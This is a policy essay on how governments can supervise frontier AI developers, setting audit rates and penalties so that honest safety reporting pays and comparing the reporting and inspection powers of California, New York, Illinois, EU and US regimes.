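Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation when the government cannot measure the result and the industry varies too much, including over time, for a standard technical rule. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well because, although there are few developers, their methods change quickly. American bank supervision already works this way, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that draws on finance and nuclear power. The Federal Reserve mainly checks whether a bank has strong processes for finding and managing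 its own risks. It examines the underlying data on especially important questions, or when it suspects that the bank's account is inadequate or misleading.

Coglianese and Lazer stress that the benefits of this approach are only potential. A firm that does not share the public's goal can write an excellent plan and then neglect it, so someone has to compare the plan with what the firm's staff do.

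### What trust gains and what it costs

Trust requires little from a regulator and can bring in information that no official would have known to ask for. A developer that expects fair treatment may mention a strange test result before it understands what the result means. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to find their own company's rules reasonable than the government's, and so may comply with them better.

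But trust can reward the dishonest firm. Two developers' models might both turn out to be good at planning work with dangerous pathogens. One developer reports this and spends two months on extra safeguards, while the other reports the result of a weaker test and launches at once. The dishonest developer gains two months on the honest one, whose managers will notice that honesty put them behind. This happens unless the regulator checks often enough to make lying too risky, and game theorists have tried to calculate how often that is.

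Wills expects candid companies to receive lighter oversight, which could make this worse if officials mistake reassuring reports for candid ones. Officials have better evidence of candour when a company reports unwelcome results and their own checks find nothing worse.

Self-reporting can fail even when nobody lies. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks that legal uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers may be part of the reason. If so, a clearer rule would help the AI Office more than developers'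 goodwill would.

A government can also rely entirely on promises, as with the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) considers a firmer version, in which developers accept supervision by contract. It concedes that a contract is weakest when supervision is most needed, because a developer ordered to stop years of valuable work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another country. The paper proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers insist on supervision, so that leaving becomes expensive. It expects this to bind only willing developers, and concludes that the most powerful systems will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions in law. Contracts would still build up expertise while legislators write the statute.

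### When to give officials discretion

If tests go out of date, firms game the measures and reports leave things out, someone has to notice and decide what to do. That is an argument for officials with discretion. The three conditions that Wills sets for it in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* lead to different levels of confidence when a regulator applies them to the biological requirement:

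- No other kind of regulation can achieve the aim. This seems true at present, because fixed tests age, attacks are too rare to measure, and damages awarded by a court after an epidemic would come too late. It could stop being true. If researchers agreed on a reliable test, a plain rule might be enough.
- The aim matters more than the risks of giving discretion to public servants. This is easy to accept when the aim is to prevent mass deaths. It would be much harder to accept for a rude chatbot, so the law should confine the discretion to severe risks.
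- Supervision could achieve the aim. This is the most doubtful condition, since it requires officials who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators can do this. They consider it significantly easier to assess a company's safety practices than to specify them, and would let regulators ask independent experts for help. This is plausible when the company presents its evidence fairly, but even an expert may approve a case that leaves out the worst test result if the company chose its evidence to mislead. Wills's last condition is therefore much easier to meet if officials can see the raw records as well as the company's argument.

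Supervisors' discretion is especially useful against a dishonest firm. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the more structured and predictable the reporting is, the more easily a company can satisfy it while ignoring its purpose. Volkswagen could prepare for an emissions test that followed a published speed schedule, but it would have had more trouble if an official could arrive unannounced and take any car on an ordinary trip.

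The same freedom lets a weak official do more harm. The essay accepts that discretion worsens regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the interests of the firms it oversees. Wills also grants that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability, although he thinks they often use it effectively. Two developers with the same test result might receive different treatment, and the public might never learn why because the evidence is confidential. Written reasons and a right of appeal would help, but appeals mainly correct decisions that are too harsh, since a company won't appeal against a decision in its favour. Someone outside the supervisory team should therefore also review a sample of the lenient decisions.

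Critics of early regulation worry that it will entrench the wrong practices. Coglianese and Lazer give this worry some support, observing that firms required to install a particular pollution control may rely on it and neglect changes that would reduce their use of the polluting chemical. Similarly, an AI law that required developers to train models to refuse dangerous questions could draw effort away from removing dangerous material from the training data, which might work better.

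One remedy is to keep technical detail out of statutes. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Parliament leave most thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to competent and well-resourced authorities. An agency can usually correct a mistake faster than a legislature. Schuett and colleagues warn that private standard-setting bodies may also be slow, because many parties must agree.

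Delegation doesn't entirely remove the problem. Officials who approve one developer's plan will tend to measure the next plan against it, so current practice can become the standard without anyone deciding that it should. An expiry date on each detailed requirement would force the regulator to justify it again.

Schuett and colleagues think that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, but they find it unclear whether this favours rules or principles, although people who expect developers to mislead often want stricter rules for that reason. A company with reasons to mislead will interpret a principle to suit itself and look for loopholes in a rule. They conclude that developers need close oversight in either case. They would accept a more rule-heavy system if adequate safety measures already existed and lawmakers could write them down, if people outside the companies could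 develop such measures comparably well, and if legal certainty were a key aim. Anyone who believes these conditions already hold should want more rules now.

### The decision table

The regulator should ask the questions below about each requirement separately, and should answer the last one for each firm.

| Question | If so | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials measure the result? | Monitor performance, under normal conditions and with tests the firm cannot predict | Use rules where safe practice is clear; otherwise require a plan and examine it |
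| Does the regulator know what safe practice is? | Write a rule, if the practice changes slowly | Set a principle, let the firm propose the means, and oversee it closely |
| Could society absorb one failure? | Start with trust and occasional checks, and tighten them after a failure | Demand evidence before release, whatever the firm's record |
| Are there only a few firms? | Assign officials to each one and give them discretion | Rely more on rules, standard reports and inspections of a sample |
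| Have checks confirmed this firm's reports, including the unwelcome ones? | Reduce routine checks | Ask for raw records and repeat the firm's tests |

The answers for the biological requirement are mixed. Officials can't measure attacks, but they can measure how well a model's safeguards resist skilled testers. They know that a developer should record which version it tested, but they don't know which score is safe. One failure could kill many people. There are few firms to supervise. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six American companies at the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten. The Federal Reserve gives its fullest supervision to eight bank holding companies, so a dedicated team for each AI developer seems feasible. Schuett and colleagues add that frontier companies are large enough to cope with the uncertainty of broad principles,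 though a small newcomer may not be.

A sensible regulator would therefore use a different approach for each part of the requirement. Rules should cover the parts that make checking possible, such as keeping logs, identifying model versions, giving notice of a release and reporting incidents by a deadline. These duties go out of date slowly, and a breach is fairly easy to prove. Performance monitoring suits the safeguards, because officials can test them by attacking the version that customers use. The developer should choose its own methods for finding dangerous abilities, but it should have to explain why they would work, and officials should be able to reject the explanation.

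Trust is best kept for information that officials would not know to request, such as an engineer's unease about an odd result or an early guess about what the next model can do. A developer will share such things only if officials do not hold candid but mistaken guesses against it. Officials can later check a few of the things it shares.

Officials may then hold two developers to the same requirement but check one more closely than the other. A developer that has reported bad results, and whose reports have proved accurate, could run most of its own biology tests while officials repeat a few. One that left out a bad result should have to let outsiders run all of them for a time. Both would still have to pass the test of their safeguards before release, because an epidemic would be just as deadly if the developer had a good record. A new developer has no record, so officials should check it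 closely until it has one.

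## Set audit rates and penalties so that honesty pays

Game theorists work out how closely to check a developer by comparing what it gains from a false report with what it can expect to lose.

### The honesty condition

Suppose a developer has a bad test result. If it reports the result, it has to delay its launch and gains nothing. If it files a false report and nobody finds out, it gains an amount V. If officials find out in time, it forgoes V and also loses L, which includes the fine and any other penalty. The detection probability, p, is the chance that officials find a given false report. The expected gain from lying is therefore

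(1 − p)V − pL

Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which happens when

p ≥ V / (V + L)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) starts from the same payoffs for AI agents that report to one another and adds the cost of writing each report. An honest report may cost more than a false one because it requires real tests. If it costs D more, the condition becomes p ≥ (V + D) / (V + L). The paper's printed inequality swaps the two reporting costs, but its payoffs lead to this version.

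Now take an invented developer with an annual turnover of $70 billion, which would gain $2 billion by hiding a bad result.

- If the fine is $1 million, honesty pays only when p is at least 99.95%.
- If the fine is 3% of turnover, or $2.1 billion, p must be at least about 49%.
- If p is only 10%, the loss must be at least $18 billion.

The first two fines match legal maximums. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the EU AI Act allows up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. Ten violations fined at California's maximum would lower the required p only to 99.5%. A company might still be honest under the California law, but almost entirely because it feared losing customers, lawsuits or employees.

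The condition assumes that officials find the lie early enough to take the gain away. If the developer has already earned the $2 billion and can keep it, honesty pays only when pL is at least V. With a fine of $2.1 billion, the regulator then needs a detection probability of about 95% instead of 49%. A law that makes companies surrender the profits from a false report as well as pay the fine therefore roughly halves the detection rate the regulator needs.

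Legislators can also set the fine as a multiple of the developer's gain from misreporting. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of China's export-control authority, which fines companies between five and ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. If a developer has to give up its gain and pay nine times as much again, misreporting stops being profitable on average once the chance of detection reaches 10%, whatever the size of the gain. A court would still have to estimate the gain, but it could do so afterwards, using the company's accounts.

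### Audit more reports or catch more lies

Officials can miss a lie because they never audited the report or because the audit failed to uncover it. The detection probability is therefore the audit rate times the catch rate (the share of lies in audited reports that the audits uncover). A regulator that audits half of all reports and catches 40% of the lies in them has a detection probability of 20%, so the hypothetical developer must stand to lose $8 billion if caught.

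| Audit rate | Catch rate | Detection probability | Loss needed if the developer forgoes the $2 billion | Loss needed if it keeps the $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 10% | $18 billion | $20 billion |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

If audits catch only 40% of false reports, a $2.1 billion fine would be too small to deter them, even if the regulator audited every report. The regulator would need better audits, such as ones that repeat the developer's tests instead of reading about them.

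*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar calculation for data protection. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a deficiency in any control inspected. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three yearly audits. The book recommends using automated checks to raise the catch rate and inspecting the controls most likely to be deficient.

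Repeated audits would help less with a frontier developer. The figure for three years assumes that the deficiency stays in place and that each audit has an independent chance of finding it. But a developer may replace a model within months, which leaves time for only one audit. If the auditors missed a lie because they lacked access to the test logs, they will probably miss it again next year.

The form of the report also affects the catch rate. Bańka and Chudziak had one AI agent propose trades and another approve or reject them. The first agent attached specific claims that the second could check, such as that the risk was within a limit. The second agent rarely approved bad trades, however often it audited. The result is only weak evidence for audits, because the second agent also rejected borderline proposals that lacked checkable claims, and that rule may have prevented most of the bad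 approvals. A regulator could copy the rule by rejecting any safety report that doesn't state the model version, the number of test runs and every score.

### Why regulators stop auditing

A regulator may threaten to audit half of all reports and then audit fewer. Suppose that an audit costs $10 million, that catching a false report is worth $500 million to the public, and that an audit catches 40% of false reports. An audit is then worth its cost only if the report has at least a 5% chance of being false, since 5% × 40% × $500 million is $10 million. Once every developer is honest, each audit costs $10 million and catches nothing, so a regulator that watches its budget will cut back. A developer that notices will then start to lie.

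Game theorists call this an inspection game. It settles where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In this example, the developer lies 5% of the time, and the regulator audits just often enough that the developer gains nothing on average from lying. If lawmakers raise the developer's loss from $8 billion to $18 billion, the regulator can save money by auditing 25% of reports instead of 50%, but the developer still lies 5% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies an inspection game to AI models that check one another's work, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It notes that researchers have disputed whether the paradox holds when the game is repeated or has more players.

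Real officials don't reconsider whether to audit after every report, and many would keep auditing out of duty. But a finance ministry could still cut the audit budget if five years of audits found no false reports.

The regulator can solve this problem by committing to an audit rate that it cannot later reduce. If the developer stands to lose $8 billion and knows that the regulator will audit slightly more than half of its reports whatever happens, it does best by never lying. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period while the other side counts them. An inspector who can commit to a strategy does better than one who cannot, an advantage known as "inspector leadership".

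Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits never leave a regulator worse off if it commits to its audit rates. A legislature could make that commitment believable by writing a minimum audit rate into law and funding the audits separately. The regulator could then choose reports by public lottery, so developers would know how many audits to expect but not which reports would be audited. However, most audits of honest companies will find nothing, and someone will have to justify the expense every year.

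A regulator that wants to audit may not have the staff, and developers will try to guess whether it does. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a company that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out audits. Each period without an audit makes the company more inclined to think the inspector can't. After enough of these periods, the company expects few audits even if the inspector is able and trying as hard as possible, so extra willingness to audit may no longer deter it. A completed audit can reverse this, even if it finds no fault, because it proves the inspector can do the work. A new AI supervisor should therefore complete a few audits early and announce that it has done so.

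*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users to the problem. In its model, users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to pay extra to build safely, and regulators choose whether to pay to enforce the rules. Members of each group copy peers who do better. Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforced the rules, so enforcement only costs them money. In the long run, no regulators in the model enforce the rules, however severe the punishment for developers.

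Alalawi and colleagues then give regulators a reward for catching unsafe developers. In some simulations, behavior cycles: regulators enforce the rules, developers comply, regulators find nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again. Enforcement can last if users know how well each regulator performs and refuse to use AI when the regulator performs badly. A negligent regulator then loses its funding, which is worth 4 units in the simulations. Developers build safely when enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 units, but not when it costs 5, which is more than the funding.

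Users' refusal to adopt AI seems a weak safeguard against severe risks, because an epidemic that a model helped to cause could harm people who never used the model. A regulator whose funding depends on adoption would also have a reason to make AI look safe. A government could keep the funding incentive but tie it to independent reviews of how well the agency audits.

### How to reward auditors

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying auditors a bounty for each violation fails because it works too well at first, even though it looks efficient for the government to pay only for results. They model private auditors that a government licenses to oversee AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. Investing costs the auditor 1 unit and lets it catch unsafe work 60% of the time; without investing, it catches nothing. The companies see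 the auditor's choice and then decide how safe to be.

If the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch, a good auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1 unit. A poor auditor breaks even, so auditors stop investing and companies remain unsafe. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty tempts auditors to invent or exaggerate violations.

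The recommended alternative is "vigilant incentives," in which the government pays every auditor 1.2 units but takes the money back if the auditor misses unsafe work it should have caught. A good auditor with well-behaved clients now ends up with 0.2 units after costs, while a poor auditor with unsafe clients ends up with nothing. Many auditors in the simulations therefore invest in catching unsafe work, though some still become complacent.

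This scheme works only if the government has its own inspectors who can find what the auditors missed. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models an investor who commits in advance to how thoroughly it will recheck an auditor's work. In the model, the auditor's effort is proportional to how thorough the rechecking is. Effort also falls when bad firms are rare, which suggests that rechecks matter most for auditors whose clients have a good reputation.

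*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, 2024) simulates 50 AI companies, many more than there are frontier developers. It reports that paying auditors helps less in a market of about 10 companies. The argument against bounties depends less on the number of companies, because even a single company can behave well whenever it sees a capable auditor.

Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government that audits every company itself. When both are equally good at detection, the government deters more unsafe work but slows more companies whose work carries little risk. They favour the private market on balance, because private auditors stop investing where they cannot deter anyone. They accept that needless delays matter less once AI can do enough harm to outsiders. Someone mainly worried about mass deaths could therefore use the same model to argue for direct government audits.

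### How far good conduct should reduce checks

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its model, a player checks its partner every round until the partner has behaved well often enough, and then checks only occasionally. If an occasional check reveals bad behaviour, the player goes back to checking every round. In the model, this kind of trust encourages cooperation when checks take a lot of resources and the temptation to cheat is strong. It also helps when players make honest mistakes, because a player that checks every round can end a good relationship over a single slip.

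One strategy for exploiting trust is to behave well until checks become rare and then cheat every time. Suppose a developer starts cheating with 20 reports left, and the regulator has a 10% chance of checking each report and always detects a lie when it checks. On average, the developer files about nine false reports before the regulator catches it or the reports run out. If the regulator checks half of the reports, the average falls to about two. Even two false reports could be too many if they concern biological weapons.

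Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply this definition of trust to people who use AI systems and can check how safe they are. They find three stable outcomes: developers build unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that many people adopt, or safe systems that many people adopt. The last outcome requires penalties that exceed the extra cost of building safely, and checks cheap enough that users keep making them at least occasionally. The model has no separate regulator, so its results apply to official audits only by analogy.

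The honesty condition limits how far a regulator can safely reduce audits. If a developer would gain $2 billion by getting away with its most profitable lie and lose $18 billion if caught, the chance of detection must stay at 10% or more, however good the developer's record is. If an audit catches such a lie 40% of the time, the regulator must audit at least a quarter of the reports that could contain one. A good record can therefore justify cutting the audit rate from 80% to 25%, but no lower.

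### Choose the right reports, tests and companies

Developers gain more from some false claims than from others. Das and colleagues study a benefits agency that wants applicants to report truthfully. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim before applicants choose what to report. The agency should most often audit the claims that bring the most money relative to the penalty, and it need not audit claims that nobody gains by faking.

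An AI regulator could use the same approach. Suppose a developer loses $2.1 billion if it is caught lying. To deter a false claim worth $2 billion, such as a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold, the regulator needs a 49% chance of detecting it. For a false claim worth $200 million, it needs only about a 9% chance. When a developer admits that its model is dangerous, officials have little reason to suspect exaggeration and should concentrate on the safeguards.

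Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a lie and that there are so many applicants that no single one affects the overall pattern of claims. Under these conditions, the agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after it sees the claims. That result may not hold with five or ten AI developers, because a single surprising report could be a good reason to audit more.

A developer may also pass a test by combining models that would each fail it. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can keep unsafe providers out of a market without driving out safe ones. In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee for a licence, and how much it may earn depends on its test results. The regulator sets the terms so that a provider can expect to earn back the fee if it follows the rules, but not if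 it breaks them.

They prove that such a scheme exists only if every mixture of failing results also counts as a failure (and, as a technical condition, so do results exactly on the boundary). Checklists often violate the first condition. Suppose a checklist has two safety tests, each with a pass mark of 60%. One model scores 90% and 40%, another scores 40% and 90%, and both fail. A developer that sends each question to one of them at random would average 65% on both tests and pass without improving either model. If the regulator fails every such mixture, it also has to fail an honest developer whose single model scores 65% on both. A regulator with inspection powers could avoid this dilemma by finding out which models the service uses and testing each one separately.

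Rules can also make products less safe if they apply to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for medical use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers and a fixed equal split of the revenue, shows the effect. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $4 million. A company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the square of the units it adds, so one unit costs $1 million and two cost $4 million. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has two, and the developer earns a $3 million profit.

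Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.6 units of safety. The developer can add nothing and let the specialist meet the minimum alone. The developer's profit then rises to $3.2 million, while the product's safety falls from 2 units to 1.6. If the regulator also requires the developer to add at least 1 unit, the product's safety returns to 2 units.

In this model, "weak" means a low safety standard and all companies obey the rules, so it can't show what happens when fines are too low or companies lie. It does give a reason to supervise frontier developers directly, since hospitals and banks that use their AI systems may be unable to make up for safety work the developers skipped.

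### Where the models break down

The regulator knows neither V nor p. A developer's gain from a lie depends on how many customers it would have lost during a delay and whether a rival would have overtaken it, and even the developer can only guess at these. If its executives believe that the first company to automate AI research will dominate the industry, they may put V at $200 billion. A fine of $2.1 billion would then deter lying only if the probability of detection were at least about 99%.

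The detection probability is hard to measure because nobody can count the lies that every audit missed. Bova and colleagues suggest that an observer could estimate it from the reliability of existing audits, but they worry that a government might learn the answer too late to change course. Having two teams audit the same reports separately would also give an estimate. If the second team finds five false statements and the first team found three of those five, the first team's catch rate is about 60%. This estimate is probably too high, since both teams will miss the lies that are hardest to find. Deterrence also depends on what the developer believes the detection probability is, which may differ from the true figure.

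A company's managers may gain from a lie even when the company would not. The manager who signs a safety report may receive a $10 million bonus for an on-time launch, while the shareholders pay any fine. Suppose the manager would lose both the bonus and a job worth another $5 million if officials discovered a lie. Honesty then pays for the manager only when p is at least 67%. A fine of $2.1 billion and a detection probability of 50% would make honesty pay for the company, but the manager would still expect to gain by lying. Penalizing the people who sign reports could remove this incentive, though it might also make them afraid to sign honest reports that could turn out to be wrong.

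The simulations by Bova, Alalawi and their colleagues have a related weakness, because they assume that companies learn by copying more successful ones over many rounds. Bova and colleagues concede that large AI companies may plan further ahead. A handful of developers that each release a few important models a year also have little opportunity to learn by trial and error.

Fines are a weak deterrent against catastrophe because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A fine of $1 trillion deters it no more than one that takes everything it has. This is another reason to demand evidence of safety before release, when officials can still prevent both the harm and the company's gain.

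Finally, the threat of a very large fine may not be believable. The $18 billion fine needed to make honesty pay at a detection probability of 10% is more than a quarter of the invented developer's turnover. A court might reduce it, and a government that depends on the company's models might not ask for it. Bova and colleagues similarly note that it is very difficult to ban a powerful company from a market where it is well established.

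A larger fine also gives a dishonest company more reason to hide the evidence, for example by discussing bad results only in person. Suppose that the regulator audits half of all reports, its audits catch 40% of lies, and a fine of $8 billion is just enough to deter the developer from lying. Lawmakers then double the fine to $16 billion, and the developer responds by hiding its lies well enough to halve the catch rate to 20%. The overall chance of detection falls from 20% to 10%, so deterring the developer would now take a fine of $18 billion, and it would gain by lying despite the doubled fine. If the regulator had instead improved its audits until they caught 80% of lies, a fine of $3 billion would have been enough.

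## Write the reporting duties and inspection powers into law

To supervise a frontier AI developer, officials need a law that requires the developer to report, bans false or misleading statements about safety, lets officials check the reports by demanding documents and testing models, and punishes anyone who disobeys. Three American states have enacted the reporting duty, the ban and a fine, but their frontier AI laws give officials little or no power to inspect documents or models. The EU has that power and began to use it in August 2026.

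### What fails when a piece is missing

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can plan an attack on a power grid. If no law requires a report, the developer can keep the result to itself. A ban on false statements would not apply to silence and could even encourage it. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the risk of a penalty gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, which remain optional, but it matters less for test results that a company has to publish.

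If the law requires a report but doesn't ban false ones, a developer can file on time and write that its tests raised no serious concerns, even if they did. Even with a ban, officials need a way to find out that a report is false. If they can't read the test logs or run the model, they have to wait for a leak or an accident, and the chance of detection may be so low that no realistic fine would deter false reports.

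A duty without a sanction is weak too, as the EU found. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By May 2026 the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, the model that set off a debate about AI and hacking, and still had no access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being pressed. A spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had formally asked Anthropic for access, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic refused. But the episode shows how much the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill.

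### The regimes compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first of the three state laws. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it rewrote in 2026 through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed 52 to 5 in one chamber and 110 to 0 in the other, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

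The US federal government has not written these duties and powers into law. It has Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and voluntary agreements. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

| Regime | Who supervises | What developers must file | Ban on false statements | Can officials look for themselves? | Maximum penalty | In force |
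|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Safety framework, a report with each model, summaries of risks from internal use, serious incidents | Yes, on catastrophic risk | The Act gives no such power | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Much the same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Yes, on catastrophic risk | The Act gives no such power | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
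| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Yes, on catastrophic risk | An auditor can; officials receive its report with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Mostly January 1, 2027; framework and audit 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office | Technical documentation, serious incidents, answers to official requests; a safety framework under the Code | Yes, in answers to official requests | Yes: documents and tests of the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |
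| Executive Order 14409 | National Security Agency sets the threshold | Nothing | No | Only models that developers offer | None | Signed June 2, 2026 |
| White House Accord | Nobody with legal powers under it | Nothing by law | No | Only if the company agrees | None | Signed September 2026 |
| UK and US testing agreements | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | Nothing by law | No | Only models that developers offer | None | Ongoing |

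The Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

The UK institute works as a partner and sees what a developer chooses to show it. California mainly receives filings, and may sue if one is false. The EU AI Office can act as an inspector. A government that decides which models may reach customers is in effect licensing them, even if no law mentions a licence.

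### What the state laws can catch

In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about such risks or how they manage them. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't cover lies about smaller dangers, though consumer-protection law may.

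The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable in the circumstances. A team that rechecks only its alarming results may believe its report, but a court could still find the report unreasonable. The exemption therefore protects honest developers who make a reasonable mistake, and also gives them a reason to improve their methods.

Omissions are harder to catch with only a ban on false statements, because a company that never mentions a bad result has arguably made no false statement about it. SB 53 closes much of this gap by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the results, by the day they release a new model. But developers can still choose what to include in a summary. A developer could run a biology test under eight conditions and report only the average, and an official would have to argue about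 whether the average was misleading.

The laws also have a gap for companies with little revenue. California and New York forbid every frontier developer to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses mention only large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and no sales could train a frontier model, lie about its dangers and owe no civil penalty under either Act.

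Lawmakers in both states reduced the fines as the bills progressed. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers there lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original fines would have been small compared with the $2 billion that the hypothetical developer in the last section stood to gain from hiding a bad result.

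A large developer also faces a fine if it breaks its own framework. This makes once-voluntary promises legally binding, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. All three laws require it to publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days, which is similar to the change log that Stelling and colleagues suggested. None of the laws lets officials reject the change.

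Large developers in California must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal deployment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the state's office agrees to it. Neither state sets a minimum number of these assessments, so a company that rarely assesses its internal models will have little to summarise.

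California officials cannot easily check these filings. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and details that could harm security if published. Developers must keep the full text for five years, but the law gives no official the right to read it. The attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit or under other laws, but would normally need a reason to suspect a problem. A legislature could fix this with one sentence allowing the supervisor to inspect the unredacted documents and the test records behind them on request, without grounds for suspicion.

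New York comes somewhat closer to supervision. Its new office, part of the department that regulates banks and insurers, can require further reports by regulation, without new legislation. From January 2027, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has filed a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs.

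The requirement to file a statement works like a register rather than a licence, because the Act lists no safety grounds on which the office could refuse the statement. If a company fails to file, the office can charge it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the costs it should have paid.

Illinois leaves inspection to independent auditors rather than officials. Its law is the first in any US state to require AI developers to hire them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The agency and the attorney general then receive a copy of the report, from which the developer may remove trade secrets and security details. The state will therefore depend on the auditor's judgement about the most sensitive evidence.

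### Voluntary cooperation

President Trump planned to sign a broader AI executive order in May 2026 but postponed the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order he signed on June 2 focuses on cybersecurity. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking skills and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials.

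The order also requires agencies to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom it can choose together with officials. Those partners, who might include the defenders of a bank's network, could get the model well before its public release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

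A voluntary scheme can still produce good evidence. The UK AI Security Institute was the only government body that had tested Mythos directly by May 2026, according to The Decoder, although the EU had a binding AI law and the UK did not. Developers may share more with a body that can't punish them. But they may also decide how long the body has access and which version it sees, and a company with something to hide would want to control both.

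Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. That would require Congress or a later order, because the current order makes participation voluntary. The framework also measures only cyber capabilities, so a developer that took part fully could still mislead the government about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

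The White House Accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. But a large developer that knowingly and falsely claims to manage catastrophic risk as the Accord requires may violate California's ban on misleading statements. A company could avoid this by saying nothing about its compliance, so the Accord would be more useful if it required signatories to report regularly and publicly on what they had done.

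### Restricting models without published criteria

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two new models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without publishing its criteria. In doing so it acted as a licensor, although an order issued that same month disclaimed any compulsory licence.

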